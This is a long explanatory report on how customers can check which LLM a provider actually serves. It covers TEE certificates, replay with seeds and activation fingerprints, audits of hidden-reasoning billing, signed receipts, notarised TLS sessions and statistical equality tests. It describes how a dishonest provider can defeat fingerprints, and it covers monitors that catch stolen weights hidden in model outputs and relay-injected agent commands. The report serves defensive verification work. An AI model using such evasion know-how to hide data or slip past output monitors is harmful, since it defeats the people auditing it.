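ENTER.CO reports that, in the same round of disclosures, Novita, one of the hosts, admitted that a routing error had sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own API from late May to November. A certificate tied to the machine that answered would have exposed the error on the first misrouted request.

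At NEAR AI, the TEE was on and the certificate was correct, but the software inside had a flaw. NEAR AI served models with SGLang, an open-source program whose control for updating model weights can run incoming data as code. Administrators are supposed to protect that control with a password, but NEAR AI never set one. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker used a second bug, in NEAR AI's own software, to reach SGLang's administrative controls from outside and run malicious code.

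The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) reports that on 8 November the attacker could have watched requests being processed on that server, including confidential ones. The attacker also took account details for about 100 users and reached 18 customers' agents on an older system outside the TEE. NEAR AI replied that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from a vulnerability in the software running inside the TEE. It has patched its servers and says it now reviews that software as rigorously as the TEE itself.

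NEAR AI's reply is correct, and it also matters for verifying the model because the chip takes the measurement when the machine starts. Someone who can later run code inside the TEE could load different weights without changing that measurement. The feature at fault exists to replace weights on a running machine. A provider that wants its certificates to identify the model would have to remove that feature, or have the program measure the new weights and include the new measurement in later certificates.

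Because NEAR AI's code is public, outsiders could look for such flaws. teemoon, a company that makes an app for the service, reviewed every NEAR AI image from July onwards. In August it noted that SGLang's controls required no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's own software kept outside requests from reaching them. It missed both the control that could run code and the bug that let a request through. Miller knows of only one professional audit of this software, zkSecurity's 2025 audit of dstack, a program that both Phala and NEAR AI build on. Volunteers do most of the checking, and four of their reviews, including Miller's own, covered the flawed code behind Venice's encryption but missed the problem.

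## What can be checked if the provider discloses seeds or internal values?

Someone who holds a model's weights can check an answer by replay, which means running the model again and comparing the results. Replay needs no cryptographic proof or special chip, and it works on the floating-point model that the provider normally serves. The provider only has to disclose a little more about each answer than it does now.

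The checker appends the provider's answer to the prompt and runs the whole text through a trusted copy of the model in one pass, which gives the scores at every position. It then compares these results with what the provider returned or recorded. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), such a pass is three to five times as fast as generating text token by token. The checker always continues from the provider's own text, so one differing token doesn't affect the rest of the comparison.

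Replay needs three things:

1. The weights, along with the software settings that the provider claims to use.
2. The full context, including any system prompt and hidden reasoning.
3. The seed behind the random draws, or a fingerprint, which is a compact record of the values the model computed inside its layers.

Anyone can download the weights of an open model. For a closed model, the provider could give a copy to an outside auditor or a regulator, or let them work on an isolated machine in its data centre so that the weights never leave. The auditor would read the conversations it checked, so it would need the customers' permission or have to send its own requests through ordinary accounts.

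The checker could also be a second team at the provider. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a suitable arrangement. The server that faces customers logs every input, output and seed, along with the model release and code version. An isolated server reruns a random sample of the log with trusted code, and the security team investigates any large differences from the logged outputs. This requires that nobody can rewrite the log or predict which entries will be rerun.

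This arrangement protects a company against intruders and its own mistakes. It could have exposed the fault that made Anthropic's software drop the most probable token, if the trusted code didn't contain the same fault. It protects customers less, because one company controls both servers.

### Fingerprints of internal values

Replay has to allow for rounding differences. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers to one prompt in 1,000 runs at temperature 0.

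In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider keeps only the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer for every 32 new tokens. It leaves out small activations because rounding disturbs them most. Many of them are what remains after two larger numbers nearly cancel.

The provider stores the largest activations as a polynomial, so it doesn't have to list their positions. Suppose the two largest activations are a 9 at position 2 and a 3 at position 5. The line $y = 13 - 2x$ passes through both points, so the provider stores 13 and −2. The checker finds the largest activations in its own copy and looks up their positions on the line. If they are also at 2 and 5, it gets 9 and 3 and compares them with its own values. If its second-largest activation is at position 4, it gets a meaningless 5. With 128 activations, the fingerprint takes 258 bytes, compared with 262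 kilobytes for all the last-layer activations of 32 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B.

A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. The checker counts the exponents that differ. Where the exponents match, it measures how many steps apart the mantissas are, and it rejects the fingerprint if the average difference exceeds 10 steps or the median exceeds 8. In tests of honest runs on different chips, the highest average was 6.3 steps and the highest median was 4.

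Ong and colleagues at Prime Intellect tested four models on 2,000 prompts, generating 2,048 tokens for each. The check accepted every answer from the right model and rejected every answer from a different one. It also rejected all answers produced under an undisclosed system prompt, such as an instruction to praise tacos. When the two sides used different chips, it accepted every honest answer in a test of 400 prompts with 512 new tokens each.

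The check is much worse at detecting quantization. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation, and thought reliable detection might require both sides to use the same hardware and attention software.

Activation-DiFR, one of two methods from Karvonen and colleagues, is more sensitive. It compresses all the activations at a position into a few numbers with a random projection that both sides derive from a shared seed. This preserves the distances between lists of activations approximately. Take the activations (3, 1, −2, 4) and the projection (½, ½, −½, −½). Multiplying them entry by entry and adding gives

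$$\tfrac12\cdot 3+\tfrac12\cdot 1-\tfrac12\cdot(-2)-\tfrac12\cdot 4 = 1$$

If rounding gives the checker (3.01, 1, −2, 3.99), its result is 1.01, which is 0.01 away. A quantized model with (3.2, 0.9, −2.1, 3.7) would give 1.25. In practice, the method reduces 4,096 or more activations to between 2 and 32 numbers, and the checker uses known honest runs to set the permitted distance.

Karvonen and colleagues report their results as AUC, the area under a curve. The curve plots the share of altered batches caught against the share of honest batches wrongly flagged, as the threshold for flagging a batch changes. AUC is also the probability that a random altered batch scores as more suspicious than a random honest one. If three honest batches score 1, 2 and 4 and three altered ones score 3, 5 and 6, the altered batch scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Guessing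 gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization of Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC of 0.9997 from only two output tokens. To detect an 8-bit cache of intermediate values in Llama 3.1 8B with an AUC of 0.999, it had to send 0.31 bytes per token, about half the 0.63 that TOPLOC had to send.

### Text first, fingerprints afterwards

A dishonest provider can defeat fingerprints by generating the answer with a small, cheap model, then putting the finished text through the advertised model once and sending the recorded activations as the fingerprint. The checker does the same computation and finds a match. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect this. Activation-DiFR and LOGIC, a related method that records the probabilities of the top 20 tokens, can't detect it either.

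A provider can hide a system prompt in the same way, by generating the answer with the prompt and computing the fingerprint without it. TOPLOC's perfect record of detecting altered prompts therefore applies only to providers that compute the fingerprint while generating the answer.

Karvonen and colleagues reply that the provider still has to run the correct model and so bears the costs it hoped to avoid. Their own estimate of the speed of reading text weakens this reply. Suppose that the large model takes one unit of chip time to generate a token and a quarter of a unit to read one, while the small model generates a token in a tenth of a unit. Cheating then costs

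$$0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35$$

units per token, about a third of the honest cost. The saving shrinks if the substitute is nearly as expensive as the original, as a lightly quantized copy would be.

Fingerprints show that the provider ran the advertised weights over this text. They are good evidence against accidents and careless substitution, but they don't show that the provider used those weights to generate the text.

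### A shared seed

Checking the choice of words is difficult because the same model can give many answers to one prompt. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, point out that above temperature 0 a provider can always claim to have drawn any token whose probability isn't zero. Disclosing the seed prevents this, because the seed determines which token is drawn.

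Token-DiFR, the second method from Karvonen and colleagues, uses the way that common serving software draws tokens. The software adds random noise $g_i$ to each token's score $z_i$, multiplied by the temperature $T$, and picks the highest total. With the seed, the checker can regenerate the noise and find its own winner. It then measures how far the provider's token $t$ fell short:

$$\delta = \max_i\,(z_i + T g_i) - (z_t + T g_t)$$

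Suppose that "Yes" scores 2, "No" scores 1, the temperature is 1 and the seed gives noise of 0.3 for "Yes" and 0.9 for "No". The totals are 2.3 and 1.9, so the model should output "Yes". The gap between the highest total and the returned token's total is 0 if the provider returned "Yes" and 0.4 if it returned "No". Rounding rarely changes the winner unless the totals are almost equal, so an honest provider rarely produces a gap, and most of the gaps it does produce are small. The checker caps extreme gaps, averages all the gaps over a batch of tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs.

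A provider that generates its text with a small model would have trouble passing this check, because each token must also rank first under the large model's scores and the given noise. It could use the large model to correct every wrong guess by the small one, but the customer would then get the large model's answer. Many services already do something similar, called speculative decoding, to save time. Replaying such output would require a record of how the software accepted or replaced each token, and Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested this case.

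Checking text against a disclosed seed works only if the provider can't choose the seed after producing the text. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that customers set the seed with each request.

They tested both methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using 2,000 prompts with up to 512 new tokens each. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization of Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC of 0.9993 from 300 tokens. A detector with an AUC near 1 can still raise a troublesome number of false alarms, so they also calculated a stricter AUC that counts only thresholds at which at most 1% of honest batches fail. Random guessing still scores 0.5 on this version. The table gives the stricter AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models.

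| Change to the service | Token-DiFR, 300 tokens | Token-DiFR, 10,000 tokens | Activation-DiFR, 2 tokens | Activation-DiFR, 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit cache of intermediate values | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Temperature 1.1 in place of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Activation-DiFR misses the wrong seed because it doesn't check how the software picks tokens. Token-DiFR missed the small temperature change because the honest runs came from several kinds of chip, which widened the range of differences it had to allow. When the checker used the provider's chip type and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect that change too.

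Detection also depends on how the checker combines the gaps. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that ignored the model's scores for 1% of tokens and picked at random between the top two candidates. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average gap over 10,000 tokens didn't reveal the bug, but a statistic that counted only the largest gaps detected it perfectly.

Token-DiFR gives much more evidence about a batch of answers than about any single answer. A slightly altered model often matches over 95% of the original's tokens, so a short answer may be identical word for word. A researcher checking one important paragraph would learn more from an activation fingerprint, or from both methods together.

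Without the seed, a checker can still measure how surprising the provider's tokens are to the trusted model, averaged over many tokens. Detecting quantization this way takes roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens as it does with the seed, and a provider can defeat the check by adjusting the quantized model's temperature until the average matches the expected value. In the team's tests, this adjustment reduced detection almost to chance, while Token-DiFR still worked.

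At temperature 0 there is no random draw, so a customer can use Token-DiFR on an open model without a seed or any other help from the host. In November 2025 the Token-DiFR team sent 2,000 prompts to each of five public services running Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's resembled an 8-bit copy, as advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. But Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older message template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference, so their scores aren't evidence that either had degraded the model. A host could also serve the proper model only at temperature 0 and something cheaper at other settings.

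### How likely is this token under this seed?

Rinberg and colleagues developed a closely related method to catch an intruder who hides stolen data in a model's answers. Such answers must contain tokens the model wouldn't have chosen, just as answers from a substitute model do. For each token, the method estimates the probability that an honest run with the same seed would have produced it, allowing for rounding.

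One version covers software that draws tokens by a different rule. The software lines up the tokens between 0 and 1, gives each an interval as wide as its probability, and uses the seed to pick a point $u$. The token whose interval contains the point wins. To allow for rounding, the checker replaces the point with a narrow bell curve of width $s$. If the provider's token occupies the interval from $a$ to $b$, its estimated likelihood is

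$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{b-u}{s}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{a-u}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. Suppose that "Yes" has a probability of 73% and "No" has 27%, so that the boundary is at 0.73, and let $s$ be 0.01. If the seed gives 0.72, "Yes" has a likelihood of 84% and "No" has 16%, and the checker should accept either. If the seed gives 0.40, the likelihood of "No" is practically zero.

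The reported experiments use the added-noise version, as in Token-DiFR. Rinberg and colleagues generated up to 500 tokens for each of 500 prompts from a public collection of real conversations, using four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. Once the seed was fixed, only about 2% of positions left any real choice of token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the filter reduced the information that someone could hide in accepted answers to less than 0.5%. The false-alarm rate for this result is 1% in the paper's abstract but 0.01% in its list of contributions.

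About 0.1% of correctly drawn tokens on that model still received the worst possible score, so a single suspicious token proves little. The team added a second test that is more lenient on a low-scoring token if it ranks among the model's top few choices before the noise is added.

Closed providers could accept seeds too. Rinberg and colleagues sent thousands of requests with fixed seeds to OpenAI's API and found that repeated answers diverged at only a few positions. But without the weights, they could only compare OpenAI's answers with one another.

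### Counting hidden reasoning

In an example from *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), an answer of 326 tokens came with 2,624 hidden reasoning tokens, which also counted towards the bill. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, propose a way to check that count without revealing the reasoning or handing over the weights:

1. The provider divides the hidden reasoning into blocks of, for instance, 256 tokens.
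2. It computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, for each token and each block. The auditor chooses the program that does this.
3. It combines the hashes of these embeddings in a tree and sends the auditor the single hash at the top.
4. The customer picks some blocks and some tokens within them. The provider reveals their embeddings and the hashes that connect them to the top of the tree.
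5. The auditor recomputes the top hash, then uses small neural networks to judge whether the tokens fit their block and whether the block fits the answer.

The tree prevents a provider from billing for tokens that don't exist, and the relevance test is meant to catch a provider that pads the tree with irrelevant tokens. Sun and colleagues tested the method on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, using 1,000 examples from each of five collections of medical, coding, mathematical and general questions. It detected up to 94.7% of padded answers when the provider had added three false tokens for every real one. With 10% padding it detected only 40.1%, though the provider would also gain much less.

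Honest reasoning contains detours, and the networks wrongly classified about 12% of genuine blocks as irrelevant to the answer. The auditor can check other blocks, but if none passes, the customer may ask an honest provider to show the reasoning it wanted to keep secret. The revealed embeddings also leak some of the content. In a test on 100 mathematical examples, a language model used them to reconstruct the blocks' general meaning, but not their wording.

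CoIn can't confirm which model produced the hidden tokens, because the auditor sees neither the model nor the text. A cheaper model could pass the audit by writing relevant reasoning, and the right model could pass even if the provider made it write more than necessary. An auditor with the weights and the seed could determine which model wrote the hidden tokens by replaying them along with the answer.

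### Open weights on rented machines

Customers who rent machines to run an open model can sometimes check the work without running a trusted copy of the whole model. Pal and colleagues insert three test tokens at random places in a prompt and encrypt the prompt so that the host can compute on it without reading it. The test tokens don't affect the answer, and the customer knows in advance what scores the model should give them. In tests on small Llama and Qwen models, rounding in an honest run changed these scores by at most about 11 in total, while a single step of further training changed them by at least 471. A host can still skip a few of the other tokens and probably go undetected. Encrypted computation is also far slower than ordinary serving.

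*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), not to be confused with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, lets the customer check the host's arithmetic directly, with almost no extra work for the host. The host multiplies the model's public weight matrices by the intermediate values and sends back the products. The customer's computer verifies the products and does the less compute-intensive steps between multiplications itself.

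Freivalds' test doesn't help here in its usual form, because checking one matrix times one vector would take as much work as the multiplication. Merbaum and colleagues first encode each weight matrix with an error-correcting code, which spreads any single wrong number in a product across many entries of the encoded product. The customer then needs to check only a few random entries. If every error altered at least a fifth of them, for example, 100 random checks would all miss it with probability

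$$0.8^{100} \approx 2\times 10^{-10}$$

The encoding has to happen only once per model, and anyone can verify it because the weights are public.

Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a laptop without a separate graphics chip generated 7 to 15 verified tokens a second with the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4, which it could not run on its own. A desktop with a 16 GB graphics card reached 24 to 33. The method converts the weights to integers, but this changed perplexity by at most 0.2%. By comparison, FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds on an H100 to prove one token of the same model after a 1,024-token prompt. However, FlashProve hides the weights, while Maverick works only if the customer may see them.

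## What does a signed or notarised response prove?

A provider can issue a signed receipt, a digital signature over a request and its response, without revealing weights, seeds or internal values. Like any signature, it proves that the signer made a statement, not that the statement is true. Here the provider states that it received the request and returned the response. If the response names a model, the signature covers that name too, and is valid even if the name is wrong.

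### What AEX signs

Software usually exchanges requests and responses with a provider as JSON, a text format made of named fields such as the model, the messages and the temperature. In AEX, which Guan proposed in March 2026, the customer adds a field that asks for an attestation, and the provider returns its signature in a field of the same name. The rest of the request and response is unchanged.

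The signature covers a hash of the request and a hash of the response. Both sides write the JSON in a standard form so that spacing and field order don't affect the hashes. The customer chooses whether the request hash covers every field, every field except some named ones, or only named ones. Leaving fields out of the hash lets gateways add harmless ones, such as a tracking number, without changing it. But if the customer leaves out the model field, the receipt doesn't show which model it asked for. If the customer names a field missing from the request, the hash records the absence, and an intermediary can't add that field unnoticed. The customer can also include a fresh random number, which helps to expose a reused receipt and stops outsiders from guessing a short request from its hash.

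The response hash covers the whole response except the attestation field, including any model label and token count.

Many services stream an answer in pieces, so AEX links the pieces in a chain. In slightly simplified form, if $r$ is the request hash and $C_i$ is the $i$-th piece, then

$$h_0 = H(r), \qquad h_i = H\big(h_{i-1} \,\|\, H(i \,\|\, C_i)\big)$$

The provider signs the last value and sends the signature with the last piece. Suppose the answer arrives as "No, ", "91 = " and "7 × 13". If an intermediary drops the first piece or swaps the other two, the customer calculates a different $h_3$ and the check fails. If the connection breaks after the second piece, the final signature is missing. The provider can also sign $h_2$ along the way, so that the customer can still prove where the first two pieces came from.

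### Permitted changes

Resellers and gateways sometimes have good reasons to change a request. In AEX, an intermediary signs a receipt for each change, recording the request's hash before and after and the name of the policy it applied. If a reseller fills in default settings and a gateway then adds a company's instructions, the reseller's receipt links hash $r_0$ to $r_1$ and the gateway's links $r_1$ to $r_2$. The final signature covers both $r_0$ and $r_2$, so a missing receipt leaves a visible gap between them.

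Changes to answers work in a similar way. The provider signs its original answer, and an intermediary that removes private details or merges the pieces signs the change. The customer can't check a changed stream until it is complete, because the provider's signatures on partial answers apply only to the original.

These receipts identify who changed the text, but they don't show that the change was reasonable. The customer may never see the original answer, only its hash.

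To check a response, the customer's software does the following:

1. It hashes the request it sent and compares the result with the signed request hash.
2. It removes the attestation field, hashes the response and compares that hash too.
3. It fetches the signer's public key from a fixed web address and checks the signature.
4. It confirms that the signer is a company the customer has decided to trust.
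5. It follows any receipts for changes from the first hash to the last.

The fourth step is easy to neglect. A reseller can publish its own key and sign anything with it, so a customer who wants the provider's assurance needs a signature that verifies against the provider's key.

Guan's prototype passed all 60 of its automated tests. In 100 benchmark runs across five scenarios, the median time to verify a response ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds. The prototype ran on one machine with a simulated provider, so these results show that the protocol can work but not how it would perform in a live service. Signing should also be fast. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, measured about half a millisecond per receipt on a laptop.

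### A reseller swaps the model

A customer asks a reseller for the model "Large" and sends the question "Is 91 prime?" The reseller changes the model field to "Small", forwards the request to the provider and pays the lower price. The provider runs Small and returns "No" with the label "Small". The reseller changes the label to "Large" and bills the customer for Large.

Without a receipt, the customer sees "No", the label "Large" and the expected bill, exactly as if the reseller had been honest.

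If a reseller replaces a customer's request for Large with one for Small, the provider's receipt contains a signed hash of the request for Small, which doesn't match the customer's hash of its own request. If the reseller also changes the model label in the response from Small to Large, the response no longer matches its signed hash. The reseller could remove the signature, but a customer who marked it as required would reject the response. It could sign a receipt for the change, but that would reveal the substitution. It could forward the original request, but then it would have to pay for Large.

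Now suppose the reseller is honest and the provider makes the swap. The provider receives the request for Large, runs Small, labels the answer "Large" and signs it. Both hashes match, the signature is valid and the customer's software reports success.

| Who swaps the model | What the customer sees without a receipt | What the customer sees with the provider's receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | "No", labelled "Large" | The same, and the check passes |
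| The reseller | "No", labelled "Large" | The check fails because the request hashes differ |
| The provider | "No", labelled "Large" | The same as with no swap, and the check passes |

Signatures also have to remain valid when an honest reseller's software slightly rewrites the JSON, as it often does. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that signing the entire response causes customers to reject honest traffic. Its scheme signs only the fields that tell an AI agent to act, such as a command to run. On new-api, a widely used relay program, the scheme rejected every altered response and no honest ones, and added 0.0167% to response time. It protects users against a relay that inserts a malicious command, but the provider would also have to sign the model's name to catch the swap in the example.

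A reseller can cheat with genuine receipts, for instance by billing one call twice and leaving out another. Du and colleagues tested false bills, duplicate receipts and unauthorised model switches. An auditor that only checked the signature on each record accepted the first false record in all 100 trials. Their system, which also matches every receipt to a call that the reseller and provider both signed for, rejected all 1,600 attempts. But when the customer's agent software, the reseller and the provider all colluded to make their records agree, it accepted all 500 false records.

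### Why ordinary TLS records don't suffice

If the provider doesn't sign its answers, a customer might hope to use the encrypted web session as evidence. The session uses TLS, the protocol behind "https". At the start, the server proves its identity and the two sides agree on secret keys. For each message $m$, the sender uses a shared key $k$ to compute a tag, $\text{MAC}(k, m)$, and the receiver uses the same key to check it.

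When "No" arrives with a valid tag, the customer knows that the server sent it, because nobody else has the key. Other people can't know this, because the customer also has $k$ and could compute $\text{MAC}(k, \text{"Yes"})$ to produce an equally convincing record of an answer that the server never gave. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, accepts the same weakness in its records because shared-key tags are faster than signatures.

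*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that when a customer uses a reseller, the customer's TLS session ends at the reseller, which opens a separate session with the provider. The customer's records therefore contain nothing that came directly from the provider.

### Notarised web sessions

TLSNotary, a protocol and open-source program, prevents the customer from holding the whole key. A second party, the notary, helps to run the customer's side of the connection:

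1. The customer and the notary carry out the TLS handshake together, and each ends up with only part of the secret keys.
2. They jointly compute what they need to send the request and check the reply, using a method that doesn't reveal either one's part to the other. The server sees an ordinary connection.
3. The customer reads the reply. The notary never sees the text, but it signs a commitment to the text and the server's identity.
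4. The customer later shows the signed record to someone else and can hide parts of it, such as its password for the API.

The customer can't forge a reply alone because the customer lacks the notary's part of the key. *DECO* (2019) describes another protocol with the same aim that also needs no help from the server and no special hardware. This protocol lets the customer prove a fact about the reply without revealing the reply. According to *πCreds* (2026), several systems of this kind are in production.

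Anyone who reads the record later has to trust the notary, because a notary that colluded with the customer could help forge it. The reader can make collusion harder by asking for records from several notaries. An auditor who acts as the notary during the session doesn't have to trust anyone else in that role.

TLSNotary also has a faster proxy mode, in which the outside party forwards the encrypted traffic and later checks a zero-knowledge proof from the customer. The network is the weak point in this mode because, according to TLSNotary's *Proxy Mode*, an attacker can fool the proxy by redirecting its connection to a server that impersonates the real one.

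*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) tested notarised sessions on live AI services. A short exchange with Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.8 seconds directly and 2.5 seconds with a notary. By the 32nd message of a conversation, a notarised exchange took 6.6 seconds, because the client has to resend the whole conversation to the API each time. The added delay depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model.

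Long conversations also use a lot of bandwidth. TLSNotary expected an upgrade planned for 2025 to require an upload of about 25 MB per session, plus 10 MB for each kilobyte sent and 0.04 MB for each kilobyte received. A request containing 20 KB of earlier conversation would then need about

$$25 + 20 \times 10 = 225 \text{ MB}$$

before counting the reply. The public notary that Grigor and colleagues used accepted only 4 KB of outgoing data per session.

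TLSNotary doesn't need the server's cooperation, but a provider could block it by no longer accepting TLS 1.2, an older version of the protocol. TLSNotary works only with that version, and PSE, the Ethereum Foundation lab that develops TLSNotary, has paused work on support for TLS 1.3.

### The endpoint's words

The notary can't see which model the server runs. If a provider runs Small and labels the answer "Large", a notarised session proves only that the provider sent that label. Grigor and colleagues therefore treat the AI service as trusted and use notarised sessions to guard against whoever runs the software that calls it.

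That arrangement can also expose a dishonest reseller. If the reseller notarises its session with the provider and gives the customer the record, the customer can see which model the reseller requested. This requires the reseller's cooperation, but not the provider's. If the customer instead notarises its own session with the reseller, the record proves only what the reseller sent. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) proposes another option, in which the reseller runs its routing software in attested hardware that signs a record of the route and the charge.

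Customers have to check which company's server a notarised record names. Grigor and colleagues reached OpenAI's GPT-4o through another company, RedPill, so a notarised record of their session would show what RedPill sent, not what OpenAI sent.

Notarised sessions are the strongest cryptographic evidence a customer can get without the provider's support. Like signed receipts, they still allow selective quotation. If a model answers "Yes" 2% of the time, a customer who asks 100 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one "Yes", and can publish only that answer, with a genuine record of it.

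### Receipts in a dispute

Chat records already appear in court cases. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites *United States v. Rinderknecht* and *Raine v. OpenAI*. In the first, an affidavit used the defendant's ChatGPT queries as evidence of intent. In the second, the plaintiffs submitted complete conversations as evidence of a defective product. The courts in such cases have to rely on seized devices, admissions or the assumption that nobody changed the company's logs. People can easily fake screenshots, and a company can change the page behind a sharing link. Xing and colleagues propose that the user and the server both sign a hash covering all the user's conversations, so that neither can later alter an answer undetected. For 21 KB of text, this added 0.9% to storage.

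A receipt is also useful against a provider that lied. Suppose a former employee leaks routing logs showing that the provider answered requests for Large with Small throughout June. The provider could claim that a customer edited its records or that a reseller made the swap. But if the provider issued receipts, each customer has its signed statement that Large answered, and it can't plausibly blame anyone else unless it claims that someone stole its key. Customers can't detect the lie from the receipt alone, so they still need other evidence, such as leaked logs or a court-ordered inspection.

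The signed statement also has to identify the model precisely, because a provider could argue that "Large" was a product name covering several models. A false model commitment would be harder to explain. If the receipt also fixed the seed and the hidden prompt, an inspector with the weights could replay the answer.

Du and colleagues use receipts to postpone a check that takes more computation. The provider puts a commitment to its secret data in each receipt and makes a mathematical proof only if an auditor asks for one. This reduced the work during an eight-call request from 1.2 seconds to 9 milliseconds. The proofs they tested covered the charges and the match between request hashes, but not the model's computation.

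### Changes to the interface

Signed receipts require no change to the model or the machines that run it. The provider would have to make these changes to its API:

1. Accept a request field that asks for a receipt, contains the customer's random number and lets the customer insist on an error if the provider can't sign.
2. Return the signature in a response field and, for streamed answers, attach it to the last piece.
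3. Publish its public keys at a fixed address, and keep old keys there for as long as customers may need to check old receipts.
4. Specify exactly how to write and hash the JSON. Guan notes that AEX still lacks a public checking library and shared test cases, which developers would need to make their programs agree.
5. Tell resellers to pass the signature on unchanged or to add signed receipts for their own changes.
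6. Put the time and an exact model version in every signed response, preferably with the model commitment.

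## What can customers find out with no help from the provider?

A customer with no receipt, certificate or seed can still run an outside test, which uses only the text of answers they already have or can buy. The customer collects one set of answers from the service and another from a trusted source, the reference, and checks whether both sets could have come from the same model. Statisticians call this a two-sample comparison.

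The two sets of answers will differ even if the service is honest. If a model says "Yes" to a question 70% of the time, 100 answers might easily contain 64 or 77 of them. The customer therefore calculates the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, and flags the service if it falls below a threshold, usually 5%. At that threshold, about one honest service in twenty is flagged by chance. The power of a test is the probability that it leads the customer to flag the service when the models really do differ.

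### Model equality testing

Long answers rarely repeat word for word, so counting identical answers doesn't get far. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure partial similarity instead. Their function $k$ counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token or character. If $a$ and $a'$ are reference answers and $b$ and $b'$ are answers from the service, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

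$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. In words, it is the average similarity within the reference answers, plus the average similarity within the service's answers, minus twice the average similarity between the two sets.

Suppose the reference model answers "cat" and "car", and the service answers "dog" and "dot". Each pair has two letters in common. Of the four pairs that cross between the sets, only "cat" and "dot" share a letter in the same position, so the average across the sets is ¼ and the MMD is

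$$2 + 2 - 2\times\tfrac14 = 3.5$$

If the service had answered "car" and "can", the average across the sets would be 2¼ and the MMD would be −0.5. The true distance between two models is never negative, but an estimate from a few answers can be. To get a p-value, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and see how often a random split gives an MMD as large as the original split did.

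Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages and collected 250 answers, about ten per snippet. They compared five Llama and Mistral models with quantized copies and with versions that hide a statistical watermark in the text. The median power, meaning the chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%.

That figure is for token-by-token comparisons. Many APIs return only plain text, so the tester has to compare character by character, which makes the test weaker. The table gives the test's power when a service advertises Llama-3.1 8B and runs something else.

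| What the service runs | Power |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% |
| A 4-bit copy | 100% |
| The older Llama-3 8B | 76% |
| The larger Llama-3.1 70B | 75% |
| A watermarked version | 32% |
| An 8-bit copy | 7% |

A test that flags an 8-bit copy of the model 7% of the time is barely better than guessing, because it would also flag an honest service 5% of the time. This matters because serving an 8-bit copy is one of the easiest ways for a host to save money.

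Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies in the summer of 2024, all offering Llama models whose weights Meta had published. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights. Eleven failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's four. The answers from Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

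Failing the test doesn't show that a company swapped the model. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the reference answers, but a different sampling setting could have that effect. Passing is also weak evidence. All of Together AI's endpoints passed even though the company had disclosed that it used quantization, a result that would fit the test's weakness at detecting mild compression. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication. Testing the most expensive endpoint, Azure's Llama-3 70B, on the Wikipedia prompts cost 14 cents.

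### The rank-based uniformity test

Asking the same question ten times is unusual behaviour, and a dishonest provider could look out for it. The test from Zhu and colleagues, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, sends each question to the service only once. The tester must have the model's weights and do the repetition on a local copy:

1. The tester takes 100 ordinary prompts from a public collection of real conversations and sends each one to the service.
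2. It generates 100 answers to each prompt with the local copy.
3. It scores every answer by how far down the local model's list of likely next tokens each word came. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks.
4. For each prompt, it finds where the service's answer falls among the 100 local ones.

If 62 of the local answers have lower scores than the service's answer, and none ties with it, the answer's position is 0.62. An honest service's positions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, because each of its answers is another draw from the same model. A substitute tends to produce words that the advertised model ranks lower, which pushes the positions towards 1.

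The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven the positions are. It adds up the squared gaps between the actual positions, $u_1$ to $u_n$ in ascending order, and the perfectly even ones, $e_1$ to $e_n$, plus a small constant:

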